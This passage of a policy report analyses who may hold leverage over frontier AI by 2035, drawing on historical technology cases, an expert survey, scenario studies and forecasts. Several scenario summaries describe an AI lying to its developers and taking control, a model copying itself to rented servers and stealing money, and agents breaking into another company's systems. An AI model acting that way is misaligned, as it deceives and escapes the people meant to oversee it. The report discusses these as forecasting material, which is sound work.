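Seven Western companies dominated the international oil trade after the Second World War. They held concessions, which were long-term rights to produce a country's oil, and largely decided how much to pump and at what price.

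Iran tried to take control of its oil in 1951 by nationalizing the industry, but it failed because its customers had substitutes. Western oil companies boycotted Iranian oil and increased production in neighboring countries, so Iran lost most of its sales. In 1953 American and British intelligence helped overthrow the prime minister, and a group of Western companies took over Iran's production the following year.

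Those substitutes were disappearing by 1970. World demand had risen quickly and American production had reached its peak, so the United States could no longer make up for a shortage elsewhere. Libya's new government first pressed Occidental Petroleum, a smaller company that got nearly all its foreign oil from Libya. Occidental could not replace that oil, and in September 1970 it accepted a higher price and higher taxes. The larger companies, which could have held out longer, soon had to accept similar terms.

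In October 1973 the Gulf producers raised the official price of oil by 70 percent without negotiating, and by January 1974 it was almost four times its level before that increase. Governments also took ownership of production. Iraq nationalized its largest oil concession in 1972, Venezuela took over its whole oil industry in 1976, and Saudi Arabia finished buying out the American owners of its national producer, Aramco, in 1980.

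The producer states then overused their advantage. High prices encouraged drilling in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico, and led customers to use less oil. The members of OPEC, the producers' organization, supplied about half of the world's oil in the mid-1970s but less than a third by 1985, and the price collapsed in 1986. The states still owned the oil, but they had lost much of their power over its price.

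### The Bell telephone system

AT&T, often called the Bell System, ran most of America's local telephone service and nearly all its long-distance service. It also made the equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. It had been dominant since at least 1913, when it settled an antitrust dispute with the government.

The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its manufacturing business. In the January 1956 settlement, AT&T kept the factories but had to license its existing patents without royalties and stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. It kept its telephone monopoly but could not use its inventions to take over the new market for computers and chips.

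New technology and regulators then weakened AT&T's monopoly. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission let customers connect other companies' devices to the network. MCI began offering long-distance links by microwave radio. The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and they settled in 1982. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone business, which became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance service, but its share of that market fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about 55 percent in 1994. In 2005 one of the seven regional companies bought AT&T and took its name.

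### Counting the five cases

In this simple count, the leader is whoever had the most say over what companies built and sold. The table shows the year each case begins and who led ten years later.

| Technology | First holder | What moved control | How long it took | Holder afterwards | Did the first holder still lead after ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | US government | laws that admitted private firms | 18 years (1946–1964) | licensed companies, under close state supervision | yes, in 1956 |
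| Integrated circuits | US military and NASA, as buyers | growth in commercial demand | 5 years (1962–1967) | chipmakers and their commercial customers | no, not in 1972 |
| Strong encryption | the NSA | published research, foreign products, pressure from industry and lawsuits | 24 years (1976–2000) | software firms and users | yes, in 1986, but only just |
| Oil | Western companies | scarce supply and pressure from producer states | 10 years (1970–1980) | producer states | no, not in 1980 |
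| Telephones | AT&T | antitrust suits, regulators and new rivals | 28 years (1956–1984) | regional companies and long-distance rivals | yes, in 1966 |

The first holder still led in three of the five cases. Encryption is the least certain of the three. In 1986 the NSA could still keep strong American encryption products out of foreign markets, but researchers were publishing freely, and in 1988 the government's standards bureau renewed an encryption standard over the NSA's objections. If research is given more weight than exports, the count falls to two of five.

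The lead lasted in three of the five cases, or 60 percent, but the sample is too small for a reliable estimate. Even if the five were a random sample of similar technologies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. The count is some evidence against the claims that control always lasts ten years or never does, but five cases are too few to distinguish a 40 percent chance from a 70 percent one.

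The five cases are also connected, so they provide less evidence than five independent cases would. The transistor came from AT&T's Bell Labs, and the 1956 settlement kept AT&T from competing freely with the chipmakers that used it. Four of the five cases are mainly about the United States in the same few decades.

### How the choice of cases decides the answer

Control eventually moved in all five cases. The list leaves out technologies whose first holder kept control, so it probably makes leads look less durable than they are. For example, the US military launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 and still runs the system, though other powers have since built their own.

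The count depends on which cases are included. Only one of the five, encryption, is among the three Leung chose. Aerospace would add another yes, because by her account the American state still led ten years after the space race began in 1957. Biotechnology would probably add a no, since firms quickly outspent the state after a 1980 Supreme Court ruling allowed patents on living organisms. The count would then be four of seven.

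The starting year matters even more. If the ten-year period for oil starts in 1960, when producer states founded OPEC, the Western companies still led at the end of it, and the count rises to four of five. If oil starts in 1970, but the telephone period starts with the 1974 lawsuit and the encryption period in 1990, the telephone and encryption holders both lose their positions within ten years, and only the nuclear case still counts as a yes. The same five histories can therefore support a rate of 20 percent or 80 percent.

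Considering every year in which a holder was dominant avoids choosing a convenient one. AT&T dominated American telephones for 71 years, from 1913 to 1984. A prediction that it would still dominate ten years later would have been right in 61 of those years, or 86 percent. The government bought most integrated circuits for only five years, so the same prediction would have been wrong every time. An average of the two figures would not describe either technology.

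The direction of change also varies. Control moved from the state toward private companies in nuclear energy, chips and encryption, while governments reduced the power of private companies in oil and telephones. Oil and telephones are the better comparisons in this respect, because private companies lead in AI today. In both, a government confronted companies that had become indispensable. These cases support Leung's view that states can regain influence over powerful firms, but only weakly, because someone could choose other firms to show the opposite.

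### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The American state paid for the first reactors and bought the first chips, so it began with a strong position in both. Private investors pay for most frontier AI. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, whereas the government's share of the chip market was still 37 percent in 1968. The nuclear case and the early years of the chip case are therefore weaker guides to AI, including for forecasters who expect a new Manhattan Project, because a state would first have to gain a position that it already held in 1946. The later history of chips is more useful, since the Pentagon in 1979 also wanted technology from companies that did not need its business. The difference in funding matters little for comparisons with oil or telephones,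 which private companies dominated from the beginning.

The Justice Department's two suits against AT&T took about seven years each. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would double about 23 times during a similar case against a lab. This difference in speed weakens the telephone comparison most, but it also weakens the nuclear and encryption comparisons, in which the changes took about two decades.

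Chips are the least affected, because their market grew 78-fold in six years. Faster change does not help every challenger, though. If AI keeps moving quickly, people who can act by order will have an advantage over people who have to win a lawsuit, because by the time a court rules on a model, nobody may be using it. The oil producers' price increase and the export order against Anthropic both took effect almost at once.

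Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Oil fields, uranium enrichment plants and national telephone networks cannot be copied like files, and a chip design is of little use without a factory. This difference weakens every comparison with AI except the one with encryption, which spread in the same way once programmers had put it online.

Even encryption is an imperfect guide to how control over AI will move. An encryption program runs on an ordinary computer, and a good method can stay useful for decades, so a user who has it needs little further help from anyone. Someone who downloads a frontier model still depends on others for chips and for the next release. People therefore overstate their case when they argue from encryption that open weights will remove all leverage over AI.

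Leung predicted from the history of encryption that export controls would have limited effect on AI software. This has been true of published weights but not of models that labs keep on their own servers, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. The NSA never had a comparable way to switch off the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy.

**Research that improves itself.** AI systems could do the research that improves them, which weakens all five comparisons. Chips come closest to a precedent, because engineers used computers to design the chips for better computers. Slomovic describes such design tools as essential by the 1980s. They did not give the American leaders a permanent advantage, and Japanese manufacturers took significant and growing shares of the market. But people still did most of the thinking, and a rival could hire or train them. If AI systems did nearly all the research,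 a leader with more compute might keep pulling ahead, and past leads would be a poor guide to how long this one would last.

Leung's 2019 thesis extrapolates from common patterns, so by design it cannot predict exceptional events, a limit Leung accepted. One exception Leung named is a company that becomes unprecedentedly powerful because of the wealth that advanced AI brings.

As a rough calculation, suppose today's leader has a 60 percent chance of still leading in 2036 if AI develops like the earlier technologies, and a 90 percent chance if automated research gives one lab a very long lead. If the chance of such a lead is one in five, the overall figure is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90, or 66 percent. The possibility of automated research therefore raises the estimate by only six points, while choosing different starting years for the same five histories can move it by 60 points.

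## What surveys and scenario studies say about 2035

Five historical cases can support almost any estimate of how long a technological lead lasts, so researchers also look for evidence about AI itself. Some survey experts, while others write detailed scenarios or estimate the probability of particular events.

A survey records what a group believes at one moment, so the result depends on who answers and how the question is worded. A forecast gives a probability to an event that will clearly happen or not by some date. Once a forecaster has made many forecasts, anyone can check whether the events they gave a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time.

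A scenario study describes how one event could lead to the next. It helps a reader see who could stop something at each step and what they would lose by doing so, but every added detail makes the scenario less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that working through the details gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely.

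### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

Between April 30 and June 16, 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked its members and a network of foreign policy institutes abroad what frontier AI would look like in 2035. It received 362 responses, as Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Of those who responded, 237 answered every section and 119 stopped after the first two, so many of the later results are based on about 240 answers.

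Respondents answered the main question on a slider from 0 (two or three actors could build frontier AI) to 100 (dozens could). Forty-six percent expected a few actors and 54 percent expected dozens. Only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that experts who expect few builders of frontier AI by 2035 and those who expect dozens disagree about the technology. The first group expects better models to keep requiring more data and computing power, which only a few developers can afford. The second expects new methods or chips to make frontier models cheap. The two groups may also define frontier AI differently. Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of the compute, but by then the American labs had moved on to newer models. Someone who counts Moonshot's model as frontier AI will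 expect dozens of builders by 2035, while someone who counts only the newest models will expect far fewer.

Respondents agreed much more about government. Over 80 percent expected countries' AI rules to be more fragmented than coherent, and only 5 percent thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Respondents thought a binding international agreement would most likely start with a deal between the United States and China. 75 percent expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70 percent named frontier labs as the nonstate actors that would gain the most political leverage from AI.

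Brandt and Segal think this shift is already happening, because the heads of several labs joined world leaders at the Group of Seven summit in June. That is weak evidence, since being invited to a summit does not let a lab change what a government does. That month, the Commerce Department made one of those labs withdraw its two newest models.

CFR also asked which events would change the outcome.

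| Event | Who could build frontier AI | How coherent the rules would be |
|---|---|---|
| A state nationalizes a frontier lab | over 60% expect fewer actors | – |
| A serious AI accident | over 60% expect fewer | over 70% expect more coherence, 9% little effect |
| A major open-weight frontier release | over 65% expect more | – |
| Developing countries pool their compute | over 65% expect more | – |
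| A US–China conflict | 53% expect fewer | 53% expect less coherence |
| A binding international treaty | 43% expect fewer | over 70% expect more coherence |
| Large protests | 22% expect fewer, 25% more, 54% little effect | 44% expect more coherence, 35% little effect |

The answer about nationalization is incomplete, because a government that took over one lab would not change the number of builders unless it also merged that lab with others, closed its rivals or kept chips from them. The answer about treaties probably relies on a comparison with nuclear arms control, which limited the number of states with weapons.

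### How much the sample matters

CFR did not try to draw a representative sample. Of the respondents who described themselves, 84 percent were based in North America, 41 percent were at least 65 years old and 1 percent were under 35. Only 17 percent worked mainly in AI or computer science research, and 39 percent rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with AI's technical side.

Older respondents were less likely to expect that only a few actors would be able to build frontier AI. The share was 61 percent among the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 53 percent among the 64 aged 50 to 64, and 32 percent among the 95 aged 65 or older. In the two younger groups combined, about 74 of 129 people, or 57 percent, expected only a few builders. The survey's small majority for dozens of builders therefore depends on its oldest respondents. If people 65 or older had made up less than about 28 percent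 of the sample, the majority would have expected only a few.

The younger respondents may be wrong. Older ones may remember expensive computers becoming cheap, which is a reasonable precedent. But the 46–54 split is best treated as even.

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic arrived on June 12, the 44th of the survey's 48 days, so most respondents could not have taken it into account. It might have made some of them doubt that labs will gain leverage relative to governments. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 a month later was close to the kind of open-weight release that respondents said would spread the ability to build frontier AI. The two events could shift answers in different directions, so it is hard to guess how the same people would respond today.

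### Five futures from one set of switches

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop advanced AI.

| Future | What happens | Who holds leverage |
|---|---|---|
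| Plateau | progress stalls, and small, cheap models spread | users and publishers of open weights, until misuse leads governments to ban large open models in one ending |
| Big AI | compute is scarce, and Washington restricts open models | five American companies |
| Diplomacy | a model copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 | governments, mainly Washington and Beijing |
| Arms race | both states draw their labs into secret military projects | the two states, with Taiwan's chip factories as the flashpoint |
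| Take-off | AI systems do the research that improves them | the lab with the best research systems, and perhaps later the systems themselves |

The American companies have the same models in both endings of Big AI, but Europe has more leverage over them in the ending where it has a substitute. In that ending, a European company trains a competitive model, and when one American company leaves Europe over its regulations, the other four stay. In the other ending, Europe has no substitute because Washington has cut it off from large open models and no European rival exists. American companies then hint that they will leave unless regulators give way, and the threat causes a crisis.

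After the accident in this scenario, the American and Chinese presidents agree to stop companies from publicly releasing more capable models. Neither will give up internal development, because neither can check what the other is doing, so labs in both countries keep building stronger models. In one ending, outside safety researchers also lose access to the systems they need to study.

One ending of *Arms race* gives leverage to outside auditors, who don't build AI themselves. After a nuclear standoff, the United States and China accept these auditors at data centers and chip factories, and each new dispute adds to the auditors' authority. The European Union, which is at the center of the monitoring, then argues that it needs advanced AI of its own to do the job, and it becomes a third power.

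These ten endings are not equally likely. The team started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and considered all 512 combinations of answers. It then discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. The Centre for Future Generations left out the case of powerful open models without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Counting the endings would therefore overestimate how often open models lead to disaster.

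The nine questions are still a useful way to describe the present. As of December 2026, useful agents exist, the American lead over China is under a year, no developer is a year ahead of all others, and no binding treaty limits frontier models. Automation has probably not yet made the whole research process three times as fast, which is the team's threshold. One question is out of date because it counts an open model as powerful only if its developer used more than 10²⁷ calculations to train it, and Chinese labs have come close to the frontier with far fewer.

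### *AI 2027* and its revisions

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Lifland co-wrote with former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, that uses its models to speed up its own research. China brings its best researchers together under state direction in mid-2026 and steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now."

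Later that year in the AI Futures Project's scenario, researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them, and a small group of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down. China is only months behind, and they would lose power by slowing down. If they race on, the AI gains control and eventually kills everyone. If they slow down, outside researchers help the lab build an AI that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. In this happier ending, the committee members have power over everyone else, and the world depends on them to use it well.

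In the scenario, customers, investors and most of the lab's staff lose leverage as AI does more of the work and fewer people know what the lab has built. By the time of the decision, Congress and the courts have little influence over it, mainly because they learn about the danger too late. This shift in leverage does not depend on the scenario's dates. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report are a mild real example, since the evidence most relevant to a decision about slowing down stayed inside the company.

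The team has since graded its own predictions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, the estimate was 70 to 90 percent (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The August update also gives a simple way to estimate when AI will automate coding at a leading lab. The team defines automation as the point where the lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes those engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up.

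The extra speed (the speed-up minus one) is 1 today and would be 19 at full automation. Getting there would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in spring 2028. If the extra speed doubles every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would arrive in late 2027. The starting estimate is the weak point, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

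Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, puts the chance of reaching this milestone at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible and that no government, supplier or lab successfully slows it down, so they are not evidence that nobody will do so.

*AI 2040*, published by the same team at the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal whose terms each can verify. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic output still roughly doubling every year during the delay, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The two governments hold the leverage in this scenario because they can check each other's compute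 and order their own labs to stop.

A reader on the project's blog objected that the plan leaves out a likely outcome, a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that if presidential candidates believed superintelligence was coming and was that dangerous, they would compete to offer a takeover as the simplest answer. This is a serious gap, because a government that enforced the deal would already need to inspect its labs and control their compute, and ownership might seem a small further step. But buying the companies would still be expensive, so the deal does not make a takeover inevitable.

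### Scenarios that argue for a policy

Anthropic's *2028* (May 14, 2026) describes two scenarios in which the outcome depends on whether Chinese labs can still get American chips and copy American models. If Washington closes these loopholes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and their lead is growing. The United States and its allies then set the rules for AI and can offer China access or cooperation in return for concessions. If Washington does nothing, Chinese models are only months behind, and the Chinese government gains influence over the countries that adopt its cheaper models and data centers.

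Anthropic has an interest in the first outcome. It asks for tighter limits on its Chinese competitors' chips, a law declaring large-scale copying of its models illegal, and government help in selling American AI abroad. Each of these would probably raise its revenue. The company may believe everything in the paper, and its concern about automated repression is reasonable, but it is worth looking for cases the paper leaves out.

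Anthropic's paper describes only the two futures in which its recommended policy decides the result. It leaves out two other large possibilities. Washington could close the loopholes and the Chinese labs could keep up anyway, with domestic chips and better methods, or Washington could leave the loopholes open and the American labs could pull ahead anyway through automated research. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and criticizes it for refusing to consider contrary evidence. That goes a bit far, since the paper quotes Chinese executives who say that a shortage of chips holds them back.

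In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the American lead over Chinese labs grows to between 12 and 24 months by the end of 2028. Britain's AI Security Institute found in November that the best Chinese open-weight model was about five months behind on hacking tasks. For that gap to reach 12 months, Chinese labs would have to make 18 months' worth of progress in the next 25, or 72 percent of the American pace. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to make only six months' worth, or 24 percent. The 12-month gap is plausible if the new limits on renting chips work, but the 24-month gap would require Chinese progress to slow drastically.

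Anthropic's paper also did not describe a future in which Washington uses its leverage against an American lab. The export order against Anthropic's models came 29 days after the paper was published.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, contrasts two versions of 2035, "Winning" and "Game Over," and presents them as a choice rather than as predictions. The outcome depends on whether the United States and its partners cooperate. If they do, they form a market large enough to support suppliers outside China, keep Chinese equipment out of sensitive networks, and respond together to Chinese threats over minerals. If they do not, China sells cheap AI models, robots and wireless networks to much of the world and can demand concessions from anyone who depends on them.

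Rhodium's main contribution is to shift attention from AI models to the hardware that puts them to use. If AI increasingly runs in robots, vehicles and factories, whoever makes the parts can interrupt its use without acting against an AI lab. The report cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing every Chinese component in a Tesla humanoid robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. A state that dominates the supply of parts could strongly influence where AI gets used, but would have very little influence over what the most advanced models can do.

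In "Game Over," China has its own advanced lithography machines by 2035. That could easily happen even if the allies cooperate well, because China has been working toward independence for years. Rhodium partly concedes this in "Winning," where the allies stop trying to keep Chinese chipmaking from advancing and instead aim to keep a lead in total compute.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, and reject the idea of a race to superintelligence. They distinguish progress in methods from the slower work of building useful products and the even slower process of changing how organizations operate. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their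 buildings and retrain workers.

If that is right, no single group controls the outcome. Hospitals, banks, insurers, courts and ordinary regulators hold much of the leverage because they decide where AI may act without a person checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies because they think that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

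The events of 2026 support parts of both pictures. Rhodium describes adoption as uneven and most applications as immature, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Anthropic's revenue grew almost fivefold between February and the third quarter, and most industries adopt new tools more slowly than that. The dispute depends largely on whether AI research is like the rest of the economy. A lab can adopt its own models immediately, without approval from an outside institution such as a hospital, so methods could improve very quickly while everything else changes slowly. Leverage would then be split, with ordinary institutions controlling most uses of AI and very few people controlling the frontier.

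### What the forecasters' odds imply

Forecasts of when general-purpose AI might match people at most mental work give a rough idea of how soon the faster scenarios could matter. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, collects several of them. In a February 2026 update, about 2,000 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of such AI at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record, put it at about 28 percent by 2030, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put it at about 50 percent by 2030. The definitions differ, so the numbers are only loosely comparable.

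Taken at face value, the Metaculus figures imply at least an even chance that the technology in *AI 2027* or Take-off will arrive before 2035. They do not give the odds that a state or a company would control it. They also predate METR's autumn finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which would probably make the forecast dates a little earlier.

Forecasters surveyed at the start of 2025 expected the best AI to score 88 percent on a software engineering benchmark by the end of the year, but it scored 81. They erred in the other direction on revenue, expecting only about half of what the leading AI companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* adds that two people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks benchmarks mean less. The revenue error matters more for leverage,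 because labs that earn more than expected need investors less.

### Earlier predictions against 2026

Readers can use the dated events in a scenario to check how well it reflects how the world works. The table uses predictions about 2026 and early 2027.

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: AI takes over much of labs' coding in early 2026 | coding agents spread quickly through the labs | right |
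| *AI 2027*: the top lab is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | the gap was 0 to 2 months in February, and the labs remain close | wrong |
| *AI 2027*: China's best lab is about six months behind | four to seven months on most tests | right |
| *AI 2027*: China starts merging its AI labs in mid-2026 | no sign of it | wrong |
| *AI 2027*: the top company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion | Anthropic reached $68 billion and about $1.5 trillion | half right |
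| Plateau: progress levels off by late 2026 | METR measured an acceleration | wrong |
| Big AI: the leading American open-weight developer keeps its best model closed in early 2026 | Meta did so in April | right |
| Big AI: Chinese labs are more than a year behind by early 2027 | four to seven months | very likely wrong |
| Arms race: a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software in the second half of 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos did so by April | right, but early |
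| Take-off: automation makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026 | METR estimated about 2 times at Anthropic in October | roughly right |

Aschenbrenner's essay had a similar record. It predicted that by 2026 or 2027 Washington would be asking whether it needed a government-led AI project, and officials have begun discussing public stakes in the labs. It was most clearly wrong in predicting that open-source models would fade.

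In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's help with research was behind the schedule in their scenario, *AI 2027*, but that judgment may have been too harsh. The scenario has AI nearly doubling the pace of research on better methods by the end of 2026. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, methods there are already improving two to three times as fast, though other labs may be slower. Progress is clearly behind on another of the team's measures, the length of coding tasks that models can complete. In a typical trajectory at the scenario's speed, models would by now complete three-week tasks 80 percent of the time, whereas METR measured up to 27 hours at 50 percent. The two sets of tasks differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

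The scenarios were more accurate about technology than about control. Coding agents, models that find software flaws and a speed-up in research all arrived within months of the predicted dates. But the predictions about the American labs' lead, China's merger, the Chinese lag and open models were wrong, and each implied that fewer people would control the frontier than actually do. Four errors are a small sample, especially since the forecasters read one another's work, and unreleased models could mean the lead is wider than it looks. Still, control will probably be less concentrated than these scenarios describe.

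Governments have also acted sooner than some authors expected. In *AI 2027*, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the lab's security team in February 2027, after the theft. Real officials ordered a lab to withdraw its models eight months before that date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, credits the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable." The credit is fair in that the scenario expected the state to step in, but its officials worry about Chinese spies, while the real ones acted on a report from a cloud company.

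Most of these writers have a stake in the subject. The Centre for Future Generations writes for policymakers and warns about Europe's dependence. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and AI Futures Project published proposals for regulating American labs in August. About a tenth of the CFR respondents who gave their sector worked for AI labs or infrastructure companies. These interests don't make the work worthless, but an author who wants a law has a reason to write a scenario in which the lack of that law leads to disaster.

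### How many builders to expect in 2035

CFR's slider ran from two or three builders to dozens. About nine companies are at or near the frontier today, five American and four Chinese, which falls between those ends. Few respondents placed 2035 in that middle range.

A rough estimate can start from the one in five chance that automated research gives one lab a very long lead, which would leave at most three companies near the frontier. Otherwise, there might be a 75 percent chance that between four and about twenty companies stay near the frontier, a 15 percent chance that mergers, bankruptcies or a government takeover reduce them to three or fewer, and a 10 percent chance that cheaper methods produce dozens. Overall, that gives a 60 percent chance of four to about twenty companies, 32 percent of three or fewer, and 8 percent of dozens.

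The 75 percent figure is a guess. If it were 50 percent, with the rest divided evenly, the middle outcome would fall to 40 percent and the dozens outcome would rise to 20 percent. Dozens is the least likely outcome in both cases, although more than half of the survey's respondents leaned toward it. The likely builders would still be mostly American and Chinese, so an order covering all of them would need both governments.

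## Where safety effort does most good when the holders of leverage are uncertain

People who want to make frontier AI safer have to decide where to work and what to fund before anyone knows who will hold leverage in 2036. They can compare their options by estimating what each would achieve in a few possible scenarios and giving more weight to the more likely ones.

### Four possible worlds

Where safety effort does most good depends mainly on whether only a few developers can reach the frontier or dozens can, and on whether a state can lawfully stop a release. Here "a few" means up to about twenty, and "lawfully" means under a statute with published conditions that a lab can challenge in court. The June 2026 order to Anthropic does not meet this definition of lawful, since no statute clearly allowed it and no court reviewed it.

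Suppose there is a 92 percent chance that frontier AI has only a few builders and a 47 percent chance that an American law lets officials block releases. If the two are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the chances in the table.

| World | Chance | Who holds the most leverage, in order | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few builders, lawful stop | 43% | the licensing agency and the president who appoints its head; lab leaders; judges who hear appeals | Congress lets an agency delay releases; the agency publishes its tests |
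| Few builders, no lawful stop | 49% | lab leaders; White House officials acting informally; cloud companies and lenders; senior researchers | reviews stay secret; testers answer to the president's staff |
| Dozens of builders, lawful stop | 4% | regulators of the companies that host and use models; cloud companies; publishers of weights | small firms keep matching the leaders; rules move from developers to hosts |
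| Dozens of builders, no lawful stop | 4% | hospitals, banks and software makers that defend their own systems; publishers of weights; chip sellers | small firms keep matching the leaders; courts strike down limits on publishing |

These chances are guesses, and the two questions are probably linked. A serious accident would make a law more likely and might also leave fewer builders, as most experts in a Council on Foreign Relations survey expected. The chance of the first world may therefore be somewhat higher than 43 percent.

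A world with few builders can still have a great many users if one of the builders publishes its weights.

### Which world seems to be arriving

Congress has taken small steps toward a legal way to stop a model's release. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee session in August. One congressman wanted that bill to include rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Writing CAISI into law would not by itself let it delay a release, so the sign to watch for is a bill that gives it that power.

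Events at CAISI suggest the opposite. In June, Senator Budd asked two White House officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its test findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The center and its British counterpart did publish a joint test of Kimi K3 that summer. In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

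By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the testers answer to the president's staff and publish nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a model failed a test or its maker fell out of favor.

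Personal standing matters a lot when there is no legal mechanism for stopping frontier AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took Amazon's call in June, does not directly oversee AI testing, but companies trust him as a "sober actor," according to a source quoted in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Intelligence officials matter too, since the director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force on superintelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

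The frontier would be more likely to have dozens of builders if developers could reach it without training a large model themselves. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that rules aimed at models work less well as more progress comes from outside the base model, for example from how a system uses compute when it answers. A company could then improve an ordinary open-weight model well beyond what regulators had tested.

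### A rule for choosing between projects

The rule is to multiply a project's value in each world by that world's probability, and add the results.

In an invented example, a project inside one lab is worth 10 if labs hold the most leverage and 2 otherwise. A testing method that anyone can adopt is worth 6 either way. If p is the probability that labs hold the most leverage, the inside project has an expected value of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, which exceeds 6 only if p is above one half.

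Labs hold the most leverage in only one of the four worlds, where there are few builders and no legal way to stop them. If that world has a 49 percent chance, as estimated here, the project inside a lab scores 5.9 and the testing method scores 6. That gap is too small to favor either, because small changes in the invented values would shift the scores by much more.

| Change to the example | The inside project is better if labs lead with probability above |
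|---|---|
| no change | 50% |
| the lab publishes what it learns, so the project is worth 4 when others lead | 33% |
| the testing method has only a half chance of adoption, so it is worth 3 | 12.5% |
| the project does harm when others take control, so it is worth −2 | 67% |
| stronger labs are part of the danger, so the project is worth only 6 when labs lead | no probability is high enough |

The third row shows the risk in favoring tools that anyone can use. Such a tool is worth nothing in any world unless somebody persuades labs, agencies or buyers to adopt it.

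The rule also has to allow for how many people already do each kind of work. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 400 in total in 2022. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, only about a fifth of the 500, or about 100 people, work on persuading policymakers. If each doubling of a group adds the same benefit, and that benefit is equal for both groups, one more advocate among 100 would add as much as six more technical researchers among 600. Neither assumption is secure, but the calculation shows why it can be sensible to choose the less important kind of work if few others do it.

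### When a chance closes early

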